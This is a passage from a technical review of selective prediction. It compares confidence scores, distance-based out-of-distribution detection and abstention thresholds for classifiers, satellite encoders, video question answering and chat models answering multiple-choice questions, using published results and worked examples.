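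When training embeddings form separate clusters, a single Gaussian fitted to all of them can rate an unfamiliar input as more familiar than a typical training text. Suppose, in one dimension, that half of the embeddings lie around −5 and half around 5, each group with a variance of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An input at 0, in the empty gap between the clusters, then has a distance of 0, while a typical training text at 5 has a distance of 25/26, or 0.96. Subtracting the distance to a background with the same mean and a variance of 50 lowers the second value to 0.46 but leaves the first at 0, so the order is still wrong.

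Darrin and colleagues propose two scores that use only the model's next-token probabilities. One measures how evenly the model spreads probability over its vocabulary at each step. The other averages these probabilities over a whole output and finds the training text with the most similar average, so it can handle any number of clusters.

They compared the scores on small translation models when the subject changed, for example to medical or parliamentary text, and when the language changed. A Spanish-English model given Catalan, for instance, often copied it without translating. They set each threshold to keep about 80% of familiar sentences. In the table, AUROC measures out-of-distribution detection, and BLEU is the average for the remaining translations.

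| Score | New subject: AUROC | Withheld | BLEU | Other language: AUROC | Withheld | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0% | 46.2 | – | 0% | 50.1 |
| Log-likelihood of the output | 0.73 | 21% | 50.9 | 0.78 | 30% | 59.7 |
| Spread of probabilities | 0.85 | 28% | 48.0 | 0.95 | 36% | 61.6 |
| Closest training text | 0.86 | 35% | 46.3 | 0.88 | 29% | 55.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.78 | 37% | 45.4 | 0.92 | 30% | 55.3 |

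When the subject changed, filtering by Mahalanobis distance withheld more than a third of the translations and slightly lowered the average quality of the rest. Rejecting unfamiliar text achieved little because the models translated new subjects nearly as well as familiar ones, with a BLEU of 43.3 against 46.9. The distance helped in the language test, where BLEU was 18.3 on unfamiliar sentences and 60.5 on familiar ones.

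The several-clusters objection explains only part of this. The closest-training-text score does not assume a single Gaussian and detected new subjects better, yet it raised BLEU by only 0.1. Log-likelihood was the weakest detector in the table but gave the best translations when the subject changed. The comparison favored log-likelihood, however, because Darrin and colleagues fine-tuned the translation model further for that baseline. They tested plain distance on encoder embeddings, not relative distance or output embeddings, so their results do not directly contradict those of Ren and colleagues.

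### Hybrid uncertainty: choosing the score for each input

The rank sum gives perplexity and distance equal weight for every text, even though perplexity is more reliable on familiar text. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, let the weight depend on the input. Their method, HUQ, is for text classifiers, and its main use is detecting toxic comments, where even people disagree about the right label. It combines embedding distance with softmax uncertainty, which is 1 − MSP, according to three rules:

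- If the distance is below a threshold and the softmax uncertainty is not extreme, the score is the input's rank by softmax uncertainty among the familiar inputs only.
- If the distance is below the threshold but the softmax uncertainty is extreme, the score is the input's rank by softmax uncertainty among all inputs.
- If the distance is above the threshold, the score is (1 − α) times the rank by distance plus α times the rank by softmax uncertainty, both among all inputs.

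Familiar inputs get low scores under the first rule because they are ranked only against each other. If 200 of 1,000 inputs are familiar, none of them can score above 200 under this rule, while the most uncertain inputs overall score close to 1,000. If no inputs are familiar and α = 0.5, HUQ gives the same order as a rank sum. Vazhentsev and colleagues choose α and the thresholds by minimizing AURC on a fifth of the training data.

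HUQ was tested on eight datasets with two transformers, BERT and ELECTRA. When it used Mahalanobis distance, it had a lower AURC than either of its components on six of the eight datasets for each model. AURC here is a sum rather than an average, so its size depends on the dataset. The clearest gain was on newsgroup posts with ELECTRA, where AURC was 433 with softmax uncertainty alone, 436 with distance alone and 383 with the two combined. Several of the other gains were smaller than the variation between training runs.

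HUQ also limits the effect of a poor component. On Amazon reviews, again with ELECTRA, distance had an AURC of 4,693 and softmax uncertainty 3,529, while HUQ was close to the better of the two at 3,551. HUQ added less than 5% to the computation per input, compared with 400% for a deep ensemble. It beat the ensemble on three of the eight datasets with ELECTRA. A text version of SelectiveNet never beat plain softmax uncertainty. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) later adapted HUQ to medical text, using squared ranks.

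HUQ helped least where the test data differed most from the training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured this difference by training a logistic regression to distinguish training from test texts by their embeddings. The classifier could not separate them on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech, where a version of HUQ with a different density score lowered AURC by 11%. It separated them best on the Amazon reviews, where the gain was 0.3%.

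They suggest that under a large shift most errors come from unfamiliar inputs, which distance detects well on its own. The Amazon results do not fit this explanation, because distance ranked errors much worse than softmax uncertainty did. Another possible reason is that they tuned α and the thresholds on held-out training data, which contains no shifted examples. Ren and colleagues' regression did not have this problem, because its tuning data came from the same unfamiliar sources as the test data.

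## Comparisons of the scores on shifted images

Texts from two sources differ in many ways, so when a score such as HUQ does worse on unfamiliar text, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. Images allow a more controlled test, because an experimenter can blur the same photographs by increasing amounts, keep their labels, and see how each score changes.

### Calibration and ranking under shift

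In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran a large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift, according to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026). Ensembles stayed calibrated across shifts, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026).

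Temperature scaling fails on shifted images because the temperature is a single number chosen to make average confidence match accuracy on clean images. For example, both might be 80% on clean images. If a corruption then cuts accuracy to 50% but average confidence only to 70%, the classifier is overconfident by 20 points, and the temperature chosen on clean images cannot correct for that.

Both findings are about calibration, and the ranking may survive when calibration does not.

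Jaeger and colleagues tested error detectors directly in a large 2023 study. Rabanser and Papernot cite it as evidence that MSP is often hard to beat in practice. Testing several kinds of shift together matters because a score can do well on one kind and badly on another. For example, embedding distance may be good at detecting images from new classes but poor at detecting errors on blurred images of the old ones. The summary measure also affects comparisons, as Traub and colleagues showed for AURC.

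### Where the gap to a perfect ranking comes from

A selective classifier can fall short of a perfect ranking for reasons unrelated to its score. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall at coverage c the selective classification gap, defined as the accuracy of a perfect ranking minus the accuracy of the answers the system accepts. Averaged over all coverages, it equals excess AURC. They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

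- Label noise is the average chance, over the accepted inputs, that even the best possible answer is wrong.
- Model capacity measures how much more often the best possible classifier would be right on the same accepted inputs.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted inputs with an equally large set that has the highest chances of a right answer.
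- Sampling noise comes from measuring the gap on a finite test set, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test examples.
- A residual covers practical problems, mainly distribution shift and training that stops short of the best fit. It also includes tied scores and errors in setting the threshold.

If an engineer uses m examples to choose a threshold for coverage c, the actual coverage will typically be off by about √(c(1 − c)/m). For a target of 80% and 1,000 examples, that is about 1.3 percentage points.

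The five terms add up to an upper bound on the gap, so they do not divide it into separate shares. Suppose a classifier is right on 70 of 100 noise-free inputs, and the system accepts 50, of which 40 are right. A perfect ranking would accept 50 right answers, so the gap is 0.2. The capacity term is 0.2, because a perfect classifier would be right on all 50. The ranking term is also 0.2, because a better choice of inputs would have avoided all ten errors. Together they come to 0.4, twice the gap, because both count the same ten errors. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact and that attributing the gap to one cause is difficult.

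Their formula for the capacity term also needs a correction. For two classes, it compares the chance that the answer is right with the chance that the label is 1. These are equal when the classifier answers 1, so the term is 0 even when 0 is the more likely label. If every input has a 30% chance of label 1 and the classifier always answers 1, the gap at 30% coverage is 0.7. The published terms are 0.3 for label noise and 0 for both capacity and ranking, so their sum is less than the gap they are supposed to bound. Measuring capacity against the best possible answer, as in the list above, raises that term to 0.4 and restores the bound.

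On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, selective accuracy was lower on images whose labels people disagreed about. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models), larger networks came closer to the perfect-ranking frontier than smaller ones.

### Four scores on three networks

Rabanser and Papernot then compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score: MSP, MSP after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training, and an ensemble of five networks. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training and adds an abstention class. On CIFAR-100, it slightly reduced both the calibration error and the gap, and the ensemble reduced the gap most.

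Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives figures for the same comparison on Stanford Cars. In the table, the first number is excess AURC and the second is expected calibration error. Lower is better for both.

| Score | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.176 / 0.110 | 0.030 / 0.040 | 0.026 / 0.017 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.177 / 0.025 | 0.029 / 0.027 | 0.026 / 0.017 |
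| Self-adaptive training | 0.166 / 0.058 | 0.026 / 0.037 | 0.023 / 0.015 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.159 / 0.025 | 0.022 / 0.025 | 0.020 / 0.015 |

The thesis gives 0.26 and 0.23 for self-adaptive training on the two larger networks. These are probably misprints for 0.026 and 0.023, since the text says the method reduced the gap.

On the small network, temperature scaling removed more than three quarters of the calibration error but did not reduce the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by 10% on the small network and by about a quarter on the other two. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap by 83%.

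Rabanser and Papernot attribute the ensemble's gain to better ranking, but excess AURC also depends on accuracy, and ensembles are usually more accurate than their members. A cleaner test would keep one network's answers fixed and rank them by the ensemble's confidence.

A smaller experiment with language models shows that higher accuracy can lower excess AURC even when the score is no better at ranking errors. Rabanser and Papernot ran two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the first answer token as the score. On MMLU, the larger model raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and lowered excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. They interpret this as a benefit of capacity, but the excess AURC of a random order would also have fallen, from 0.308 to 0.219, by the formula −a ln a, where a is accuracy. The smaller model's excess AURC was 35% of the random-order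 value, and the larger model's was 37%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was 35% for both.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the networks' embeddings held unused information about errors. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the rest to train a loss predictor on its embeddings. On CIFAR-100, the predictor's advantage over the classifier's own estimate grew substantially during training for MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all for self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, the ensemble was the only method for which the advantage grew little. This suggests that the ensemble's confidence already contains information that MSP misses. However, they plotted the change in advantage since the first round of training, so a flat line does not show that the advantage was zero.

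### Corrupted photographs and a new hospital

Rabanser and Papernot saw the gap widen as corruption grew more severe in photographs from CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, fog, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression. The gap also widened on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection, when the test images came from a hospital system outside the training data.

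They pooled all 15 corruptions at each severity into one test set. Part of the wider gap may therefore come from mixing images whose confidences are on different scales, as Kamath and colleagues found when they mixed questions from different sources. A separate curve for each corruption would show how much ranking quality the classifier loses within that corruption.

Their toy example suggests another cause. A moderate shift can make a classifier unsure, while a larger one can make it confidently wrong. They trained classifiers on two crescent-shaped groups of points, then sheared, rotated or moved the test points without changing the labels. For a simpler case, suppose a classifier has one input x and chooses class A when x is positive, because its logit for A exceeds the other logit by 2x. A point of class A at x = 1 gets an MSP of 0.88. Moving it to x = 0 lowers its MSP to 0.5, which is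 a useful warning. Moving it to x = −1 raises the MSP back to 0.88, but now for the wrong class.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the effect of shift by a measure of how much the old and new distributions differ. The measure is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen family. Estimating it requires data from the new source. A large value does not necessarily mean a worse ranking, because the images may differ in ways that have little to do with the classifier's errors.

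### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues compared sixteen encoders, networks that turn satellite or aerial images into embeddings for other models to use. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one had random filters. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, using four datasets. They then simulated three families of physically realistic damage to the images, including cloud.

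On clean images, the first two groups were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Under shift, the encoders trained on satellite images became more overconfident. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, expected calibration error rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.44 at the third severity level of cloud for the satellite group, and from 0.024 to 0.25 for the general group. By that level, the accuracy ranking of the encoders had also changed so much that results on clean images did little to predict which encoder would do best.

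One possible reason is that embeddings from satellite-trained encoders changed less under corruption than those from other encoders, but lost just as much of the information the classifier needed. A classifier that receives nearly the same embedding for a clear and a cloudy image is unlikely to give the cloudy one much lower confidence. A distance score might have the same problem because it can only detect changes in the embedding, but the comparison of embeddings did not test this.

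Lehmann and colleagues tried temperature scaling, ensembles and a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model whose uncertainty can increase on inputs far from its training examples. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not make up for the damage. The Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

The result for ensembles looks less favourable than Ovadia and colleagues' finding, which may be partly because the encoders are frozen. Ensemble members that share an encoder receive identical embeddings, so they can differ only in how they map those embeddings to predictions. Independently trained networks can also differ in the features they extract from the image.

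Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15% and the classifiers were still overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstaining on low-confidence images cannot avoid errors made with high confidence. Even with a better score, a fixed rejection rate would be a poor response. Rejecting the least trusted tenth of the images could raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, because out of every 100 images, at most 15 of the 90 remaining answers would be right. Even with a perfect ranking, a system would have to reject 85% of the images to avoid all errors. A fixed confidence threshold can reject that many only if confidence falls along with accuracy.

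### A video with most of its frames removed

Corruption usually damages an image but leaves part of the evidence visible. Ortiz instead removed evidence by showing a model fewer frames of a video. He asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and had it report its confidence as a number. The model saw up to 18 frames in the original condition. In the other conditions it saw six frames, either spread over the whole video or taken from one half.

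| Frames shown | Error rate, no threshold | Coverage at threshold 0.71 | Error rate at threshold 0.71 | Mean reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% | 0.818 |
| 6, whole video | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% | 0.786 |
| 6, first half only | 25.7% | 52.3% | 8.9% | 0.792 |
| 6, second half only | 25.3% | 51.7% | 10.3% | 0.800 |

Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect a lack of evidence. With two thirds of the frames missing, its median confidence was still 0.9, and its mean confidence had barely changed. He therefore argues that a system should limit its confidence to what the evidence can support.

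The results in the table are better for the model than this conclusion suggests. Ortiz acknowledges that losing two thirds of the frames does not remove two thirds of the useful information, because neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing. With six frames from the whole video, accuracy on the questions the model answered fell by 3.8 percentage points and mean confidence by 3.2 points. The error rate at the threshold hardly changed, because the system answered fewer questions. In Ortiz's main illustration of overconfidence, the model is asked how one dog holds another down. It answers correctly with 18 frames and incorrectly with six, but its confidence falls from 1.00 to 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have withheld the wrong answer.

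Although the overall error rate was stable, error rates moved in opposite directions for different types of question. For questions about what a video shows, such as who or where, coverage stayed at 81% when the model saw six frames from the whole video, but the error rate rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. For questions about the order of events, coverage fell from 53% to 40% and the error rate fell from 17% to 7.5%. These percentages come from only 100 questions of each type, and the increase for the first type reflects 11 errors instead of 6. With 15 errors in 161 accepted answers, the true overall error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%.

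Ortiz also measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, using a separate prompt that asked for a single letter. These probabilities support his conclusion more strongly. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. Its average overconfidence therefore grew from about 5 to about 9 percentage points.

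### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Most remedies try to make the score more robust. In 2024, Liang and colleagues extended selective classification to shifts in the inputs and labels, and proposed new confidence scores. One is the gap between the two highest logits. In Cattelan and Silva's test, using this gap corrected much of EfficientNet-V2-XL's faulty ranking. Dividing all logits by the same temperature divides every gap by the same number, so temperature cannot change this ranking.

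Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start instead from a classical theorem in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of input x among the inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. Their proposed ideal score is the ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x)

According to the lemma, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones.

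The ideal ranking is the same as Chow's. If p is the chance that the answer to x is right and a is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

p / (1 − p) = (a / (1 − a)) · p_c(x) / p_w(x)

The factor a/(1 − a) is the same for every input, so the ratio and p rank inputs in the same order. The new approach contributes a way to estimate that ranking by modelling the right and wrong answers separately.

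Heng and Soh also use the lemma to explain when older scores are optimal. MSP is optimal if it equals the true chance of a right answer for every input, which ordinary calibration does not guarantee. The logit margin is optimal if, in addition, the classes below the top two have negligible probability.

Their first new score modifies Mahalanobis distance. They fit class means and a covariance matrix to the embeddings of training examples the classifier gets right, and separate class means and a second covariance matrix to those it gets wrong. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean of the misclassified examples minus the squared distance to the nearest mean of the correctly classified ones.

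Suppose, in one dimension, that the embeddings of right answers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. Plain distance to the right group is 9/4 = 2.25 at both 3 and −3, even though errors are common at 3 and rare at −3. The new score, which subtracts this distance from the distance to the wrong group, distinguishes the two points. It is 0 − 2.25 = −2.25 at 3 and 36 − 2.25 = 33.75 at −3.

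Their second score needs no Gaussians. It takes the distance v from the input to its k-th nearest wrongly classified training example and the distance u to its k-th nearest correctly classified one, and uses

ln v − ln u

This works because examples are close together where their density is high. With N examples in d dimensions, a standard estimate of density is proportional to k/(N · r^d), where r is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The ratio of the density of right examples to that of wrong examples is then (N_w/N_c) · (v/u)^d, where N_c and N_w are the numbers of right and wrong examples, and u and v are the distances to the k-th nearest of each. This ratio increases with v/u. The score resembles the Trust Score, but it compares right examples with wrong ones instead of comparing classes. Heng and Soh average the log distances to the k nearest neighbours, which gave better results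 than using the k-th alone.

They also add a distance score to a logit score, with a weight λ on one of them. They offer a proof that the sum of two optimal scores is optimal, but the proof is for a product of the densities that each score assumes, which may not match the real distribution. If both scores were optimal for the same data, they would already rank it in the same order, and combining them would gain nothing. A better, practical reason to combine them, which Heng and Soh also give, is that logits and distances fail in different ways.

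Heng and Soh tested the scores on image and text classifiers and on models such as CLIP, which classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. They focused on covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the classes stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given paintings of cats. They report that their methods consistently beat existing scores and the logit margin usually beat MSP.

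### What these remedies need to know

Estimating the ratio requires examples of wrong answers, and accurate classifiers give few of these on their training data. A network that is right on 99% of 45,000 training images makes 450 mistakes, but with embeddings of 512 numbers and ten class means, inverting the covariance matrix without adjustment requires at least 522. Mistakes on training images may also differ from those on new images, because the network has already been fitted to the training labels.

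The estimate can be badly wrong far from the training data. In the one-dimensional example, an embedding at 10 has a squared distance of 25 to the group of right answers and 49 to the group of wrong answers, so its score is 24 and the system accepts the answer. But the embedding is five standard deviations from the mean of the right answers and seven from the mean of the wrong ones, so there is hardly any evidence that it belongs to either group. The score is positive only because the right answers have the larger variance. If the wrong answers had the larger variance, the score would be negative for embeddings far enough out.

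Covariate shift alone does not change the ideal ranking, because the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, and so does the classifier's chance of being right on that input. But the scores do not use all the information in the input. Suppose a classifier gives photographs of dogs and foggy photographs of wolves the same embedding, and labels them all as dogs. If 90% of the images with that embedding show dogs, the classifier is right on 90% of them. If fog becomes more common and half of the images with that embedding show wolves, its accuracy on them falls to 50%, although the embedding and every score computed from it are unchanged.

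No method can correctly rank inputs unlike any in the training data without a further assumption. For example, a classifier might be right on all images of one new kind, U, and wrong on all images of another, V, or the reverse, and the training data could be the same in both cases. A score that ranks U above V has an AUROC of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Distance scores rely on the assumption that errors are more common far from the training data, which is often reasonable but hurt performance on the legal translations in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

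Some knowledge of the new data makes the problem easier. Rabanser and Papernot recommend fine-tuning on examples from the new source, adapting the model while it is in use, or importance weighting, which gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new data. One way to adapt a model in use is to lower the entropy of its predictions on the new images, but this could harm selective prediction because it raises the model's confidence whether or not its answers are right.

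Importance weighting can correct the error estimate in the earlier example of a certified threshold, where a tenth of the accepted images were dim in calibration but half were dim in use. Each dim calibration image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clear one a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The estimated error rate rises from 2.9% to 10.5%, which is the true rate in use. The estimate is less precise because a tenth of the images now carries half of the weight. Weighting could not have revealed the problem if the calibration set had contained no dim images.

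## Chat models answering multiple-choice questions

A language model answering a multiple-choice question works much like an ordinary classifier, because the answer is a single letter. A system can give a chat model (a language model fine-tuned to respond to users) the question and its lettered options, then read the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. The largest of these probabilities is equivalent to an image classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the system abstains when it falls below a threshold.

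A chat model gives some probability to tokens that are not option letters. Suppose the top letter has a probability of 0.45 on one question, where all the letters together have 0.70, and 0.50 on another, where they have 0.95. The second answer has the higher raw probability, but dividing by the total for the letters gives 0.64 for the first and 0.53 for the second, which reverses the order. Studies differ on whether they divide by this total, so their scores are not always the same quantity.

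### The 2024 study

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested the raw values on 14 chat models, 12 open and two from OpenAI. They drew up to 6,000 questions from each of five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out who or what a blank refers to). They used two prompt wordings and told the models to answer without explanation. For seven of the models, the table shows the average over the ten combinations of benchmark and prompt.

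| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | – |

MSP ranked errors better than the maximum logit in 10 of the 12 models that allowed a comparison. Most models were overconfident, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). More accurate models did rank their errors better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Plaut and colleagues therefore expected ranking, but not calibration, to improve as models became more capable. The trend, based on 14 models, has large exceptions. For example, SOLAR and GPT-3.5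 Turbo were equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 0.16. AUROC also depended on the benchmark. It averaged only 0.58 on WinoGrande, although the models answered about as many questions correctly there as on HellaSwag.

Earlier work had found that language models are well calibrated before fine-tuning, so Plaut and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) supports this conclusion. Moon compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions. Preference optimization, which trains a model to give responses that raters prefer, increased overconfidence by 9 percentage points on average but barely changed accuracy. After temperature scaling, AUROC differed between the stages by at most 0.016.

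### From a scoring rule to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − c(1 − p). Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero:

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is one half for c = 1, two thirds for c = 2 and 0.9 for c = 9. These thresholds follow from Chow's rule with the abstention penalty d set to 1/(1 + c).

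An overconfident MSP reaches this threshold too easily. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate GPT-4o. On a question with one serious rival option, that temperature lowers a raw MSP of 0.99 to 0.75, and a calibrated threshold of two thirds corresponds to a raw MSP of about 0.945.

Plaut and colleagues avoided calibration by choosing the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions. This worked almost as well as using half of all the questions, but using only 10 was much worse. The table gives points per 100 questions, without and with the threshold on MSP.

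| Model | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 → −1.1 | −112.9 → −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 → 17.0 | −29.4 → −1.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 34.4 → 35.0 | 1.5 → 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 → 38.8 | 1.7 → 27.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 → 73.6 | 60.0 → 65.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained little at a penalty of 1 because the rule withholds only answers that are more likely wrong than right, and an accurate model gives few of those. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo started level, but at a penalty of 2 the threshold added 25 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 8 for SOLAR, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence scores ranked its answers better. The largest gains are less impressive than they look, because a system that never answers scores 0. At a penalty of 2, five of the 14 models still scored below 0 with the threshold.

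### Models that reason before answering

The 2024 experiment made models answer immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the probability they assign to each answer letter depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. If the reasoning ends with the conclusion that C is correct, the next token will almost certainly be C, even if the reasoning is unsound.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared seven chat models' answers on MMLU with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration error increased in five models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B, and fell slightly in GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11. But on questions where a model chose the same letter both ways, calibration error rose in every model.

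*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning also made the ranking worse. On MMLU, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason. Accuracy rose from 81% to 92% for Llama and from 55% to 77% for the DeepSeek model. (The Llama figures are unusually high for a model of that size, so the exact numbers call for caution.) AUGRC, which counts accuracy as well as ranking, improved from 0.050 to 0.022 for Llama and from 0.173 to 0.088 for the DeepSeek model, so a selective system would have done better with reasoning despite the poorer ranking.

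Training can make the problem much worse. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, point out that this reward favours certainty. Suppose a model has two options and cannot do better than a 70% chance that the first is right. If it gives the first option probability u, its expected reward is

0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u

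which is highest at u = 1. A reward based on the Brier score is highest at u = 0.7, so it preserves the doubt.

Gao and colleagues trained four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with up to ten options per question, using both the usual reward and the Brier reward. With the usual reward, the models assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to 61–69% of their wrong answers. With the Brier reward, that share was about 1% or less, and accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points higher. Temperature scaling made the extreme probabilities more moderate but mostly preserved their order. Gao and colleagues then tried to certify a threshold for a 20% error rate with 90% confidence, using 1,000 calibration questions. They succeeded in 10 of 12 runs with the Brier reward and in none of 12 with the usual one. The models were small and wrote at most 256 tokens of reasoning,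 so larger ones may behave differently. On another task, checking solutions to mathematics problems, the smallest model ranked its errors better with the Brier reward but was 2.7 points less accurate.

Even more worryingly, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that in a weighted sum of six signals meant to pick out right answers, the log-probability of the answer token had a negative weight in all four reasoning models and a positive one in three of four others. This does not mean that the probability alone is worse than guessing, since the other five signals may already contain the useful information in it.

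A model can instead state its confidence in words or numbers. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that six reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons.

*General Decision Models* (2026) reports the calibration of 2026 models on 200 MMLU-Pro questions. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol answered 83.5% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.122. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-27B's calibration error from 0.358 to 0.105 and raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 83%. Much of the drop in calibration error comes from Qwen making fewer mistakes. A model that always gave 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is 0.165 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.17 for Qwen with reasoning. These figures don't measure how well confidence separates a model's right answers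 from its wrong ones, which is what Plaut and colleagues expected to improve.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Applying a threshold outside the model requires a confidence score and, usually, labelled examples. A simpler approach would be to state the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when p > t. This is equivalent to the earlier rule with a penalty c = t/(1 − t).

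Moon tested whether models follow the rule, using three training stages of each of his four open models (12 versions in all). On 500 short-answer questions, the versions abstained 20% of the time on average at t = 0.75. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The rule requires models to abstain more as t rises, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

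To test whether the problem was that the models could not judge their own chances of being correct, Moon also told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, but a higher threshold still raised their abstention on real questions by only about 3 points.

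For comparison, Moon applied a threshold outside the model. He asked each version in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, read the probabilities of the two option letters, and used labels from the same set of questions to convert them to estimated chances of being right. The last column is the score per question minus what a system that always abstains would score.

| Threshold t | Method | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | Score above always abstaining |
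|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Prompt with "I abstain" | 7% | 82% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | Outside threshold | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | Prompt with "I abstain" | 9% | 84% | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | Outside threshold | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | Prompt with "I abstain" | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | Outside threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

The outside threshold was clearly better than the prompt at t = 0.5, mainly because it answered far more questions, but the difference at t = 0.75 could be chance. The threshold's performance also depended on having suitable labels. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, its score at t = 0.75 was lower than that of always abstaining and 0.071 lower than the prompt's.

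His results mostly concern small models. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they too scored worse than they would have by never answering.

### Does confidence control abstention?

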